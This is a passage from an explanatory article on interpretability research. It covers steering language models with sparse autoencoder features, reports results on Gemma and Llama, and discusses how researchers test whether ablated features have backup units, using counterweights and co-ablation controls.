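| Target firing rate | 50% | 60% |
| MI | 0.31 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Fall in divergence per unit of push | 0.004 bits | 0.098 bits |

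The feature that almost never fires has more than four times the MI of the common one, but the common one responds about 23 times as much to a small push. In the approximation, a feature that rarely fires is so far below its threshold that a small push will seldom activate it.

Adding one feature's output direction to the steering vector also affects every other feature whose input direction overlaps with that output direction. The method counts all of these changes, so it can select a feature that fires equally often in both sets of texts, and therefore has no MI, if adding its direction changes other features as intended.

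The main version of the method builds the vector one feature at a time. At each step it chooses the feature that should lower the divergence most, given those already chosen. It excludes candidates that would move the model too far from a reference set of texts, to keep the output fluent.

Morise tested it by asking a model for one question on a debate topic, without specifying the type, and using the vector to steer the model toward one of seven types: criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives. A language model classified each question by type and graded its fluency and form from 0 to 5. In one baseline, the prompt specified the type. The other baseline, SDCV, selected SAE features by the difference in their average activations divided by their variances.

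The table shows the share of questions of the intended type for Gemma 2 9B, steered at layer 31. Each figure is the best result with an average fluency and form grade of at least 4.9.

| Question type | Morise's method | SDCV | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80.0% | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Causes | 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Scope | 92.5% | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 96.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
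| Implementation | 100% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Evidence | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Alternatives | 94.0% | 95.5% | 91.0% |

The method beat prompting for five of the seven types. Its advantage over SDCV was large only for scope. With 200 topics per type, most of the other differences amount to three to five questions. Morise chose the steering strength using results on these same topics, and the new method had an extra setting to tune, so it had more chances to score well.

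On Llama 3.1 8B, the method beat SDCV for every type except scope. With a minimum grade of 4.5, it reached 85.0% for evidence, compared with 49.0% for SDCV and 54.5% for the prompt. For causes it reached only 44.0%, while the prompt reached 85.5%.

None of the baselines selects features by MI, so the experiment doesn't show how much Morise gained by optimising the response instead. A second experiment shows that the two approaches pick different features. Morise used a simpler version of the method to steer Llama from harmful answers towards harmless ones. Many of the features it favoured fired about equally often in both sets of answers. Of the ten most influential, four responded to dangerous content or phrases signalling compliance or refusal, and the other six tended to fire on expressions such as "Thank you for sharing". The resulting steering vector still received better safety grades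 overall than the other steering methods Morise tried.

### Could other units have filled in?

If suppressing a feature has no effect, another unit may be compensating for it. This could be true of Patel and colleagues' incorrectness features, since they suppressed those one at a time. The identical neurons in the coin-toss network show that this can happen in principle, and there is evidence of something similar in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how removing one attention layer increases the effect of another, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this to single attention heads, where the compensation is partial and noisy.

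Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes two ways that ablating one unit at a time can miss a cause. In the first, two units act at once and either alone would produce the effect, so single ablations miss both. In the second, one unit suppresses a backup that matters only once the first unit is removed, so single ablations miss the backup. Mueller noted that researchers had found the second case in large language models but not yet the first, because the effects of similar units usually add together, which lets each unit be detected on its own.

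Some apparent backups may not be spares at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to the one they have for the opposite statement, and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the right answer. If λ is 1 at the normal activation and −1 at the opposite one, the contribution of most units was close to a straight line,

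E(λ) = a + γλ.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A backup unit would have stayed flat until the main neurons had weakened enough, and then risen. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes counterweights, because they already oppose the main neurons' signal in the intact model. Removing that signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair. The counterweights made the main neurons look less important, but reversing those neurons still removed more than half of the effect.

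The experiment that separates a feature with a backup from one with no role is to remove the possible backups first. For a feature F and a set S of possible backups, the quantity to measure is

accuracy without S − accuracy without S and F.

| Test | F has a backup | F has no role |
|---|---|---|
| Remove F alone | no change | no change |
| Remove S, then F | accuracy falls | no change |
| Remove S, then a matched random feature | little change | little change |

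The random feature has to match F in how often and how strongly it fires. Without this control, a fall in accuracy might only show that a model already missing S is easier to damage.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this design on GPT-2 small, for the task of working out which of two people received something. The researchers weakened the main attention heads in steps and measured how much extra damage removing the known backup heads did to the model's preference for the right name. The damage was already 0.047 with the main heads intact, and it rose to 0.104 with them gone. Removing random heads did no damage at any step. The rise was nearly even, at 0.014 or 0.015 per step, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' straight line better than a switch.

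Choosing S is hard. If F suppresses its backup, removing F increases the backup's effect, which can identify it. If both units are always active, this increase doesn't occur, so researchers have to remove whole groups. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives an example, reporting that removing a selected set of features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. In one case, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. This shows that the set matters, but not that every feature in it does. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) goes further by removing many subsets and checking whether each subset's joint effect equals the sum of its features' individual effects.

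Joint tests also need a control for strength. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features together, some recipes turned into templates filled with meaningless codes. Subtracting any one of the three at the same setting left recipes intact, which suggests that the features can substitute for each other. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the three features. But on Llama, subtracting a single feature more strongly, to match the total distortion, did about as much damage as subtracting three, so the joint effect there could have come from the size of the distortion alone.

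Mueller also recommends adding a feature where it is normally inactive. If the output then changes as expected from the feature's label, the feature can influence the model. This result doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature, and a strong enough push can change the output in any direction, as with the repeated "school".

Patel and colleagues suppressed uncertainty features together, and mixed features together, but they report no such test for the 137 incorrectness features in Llama. If suppressing these together clearly lowered accuracy more than suppressing matched random features did, that would support the backup explanation. For now, the incorrectness features seem more likely to have no role, because they barely predict correctness. A backup would explain why removing them does nothing, but not why they carry so little information.
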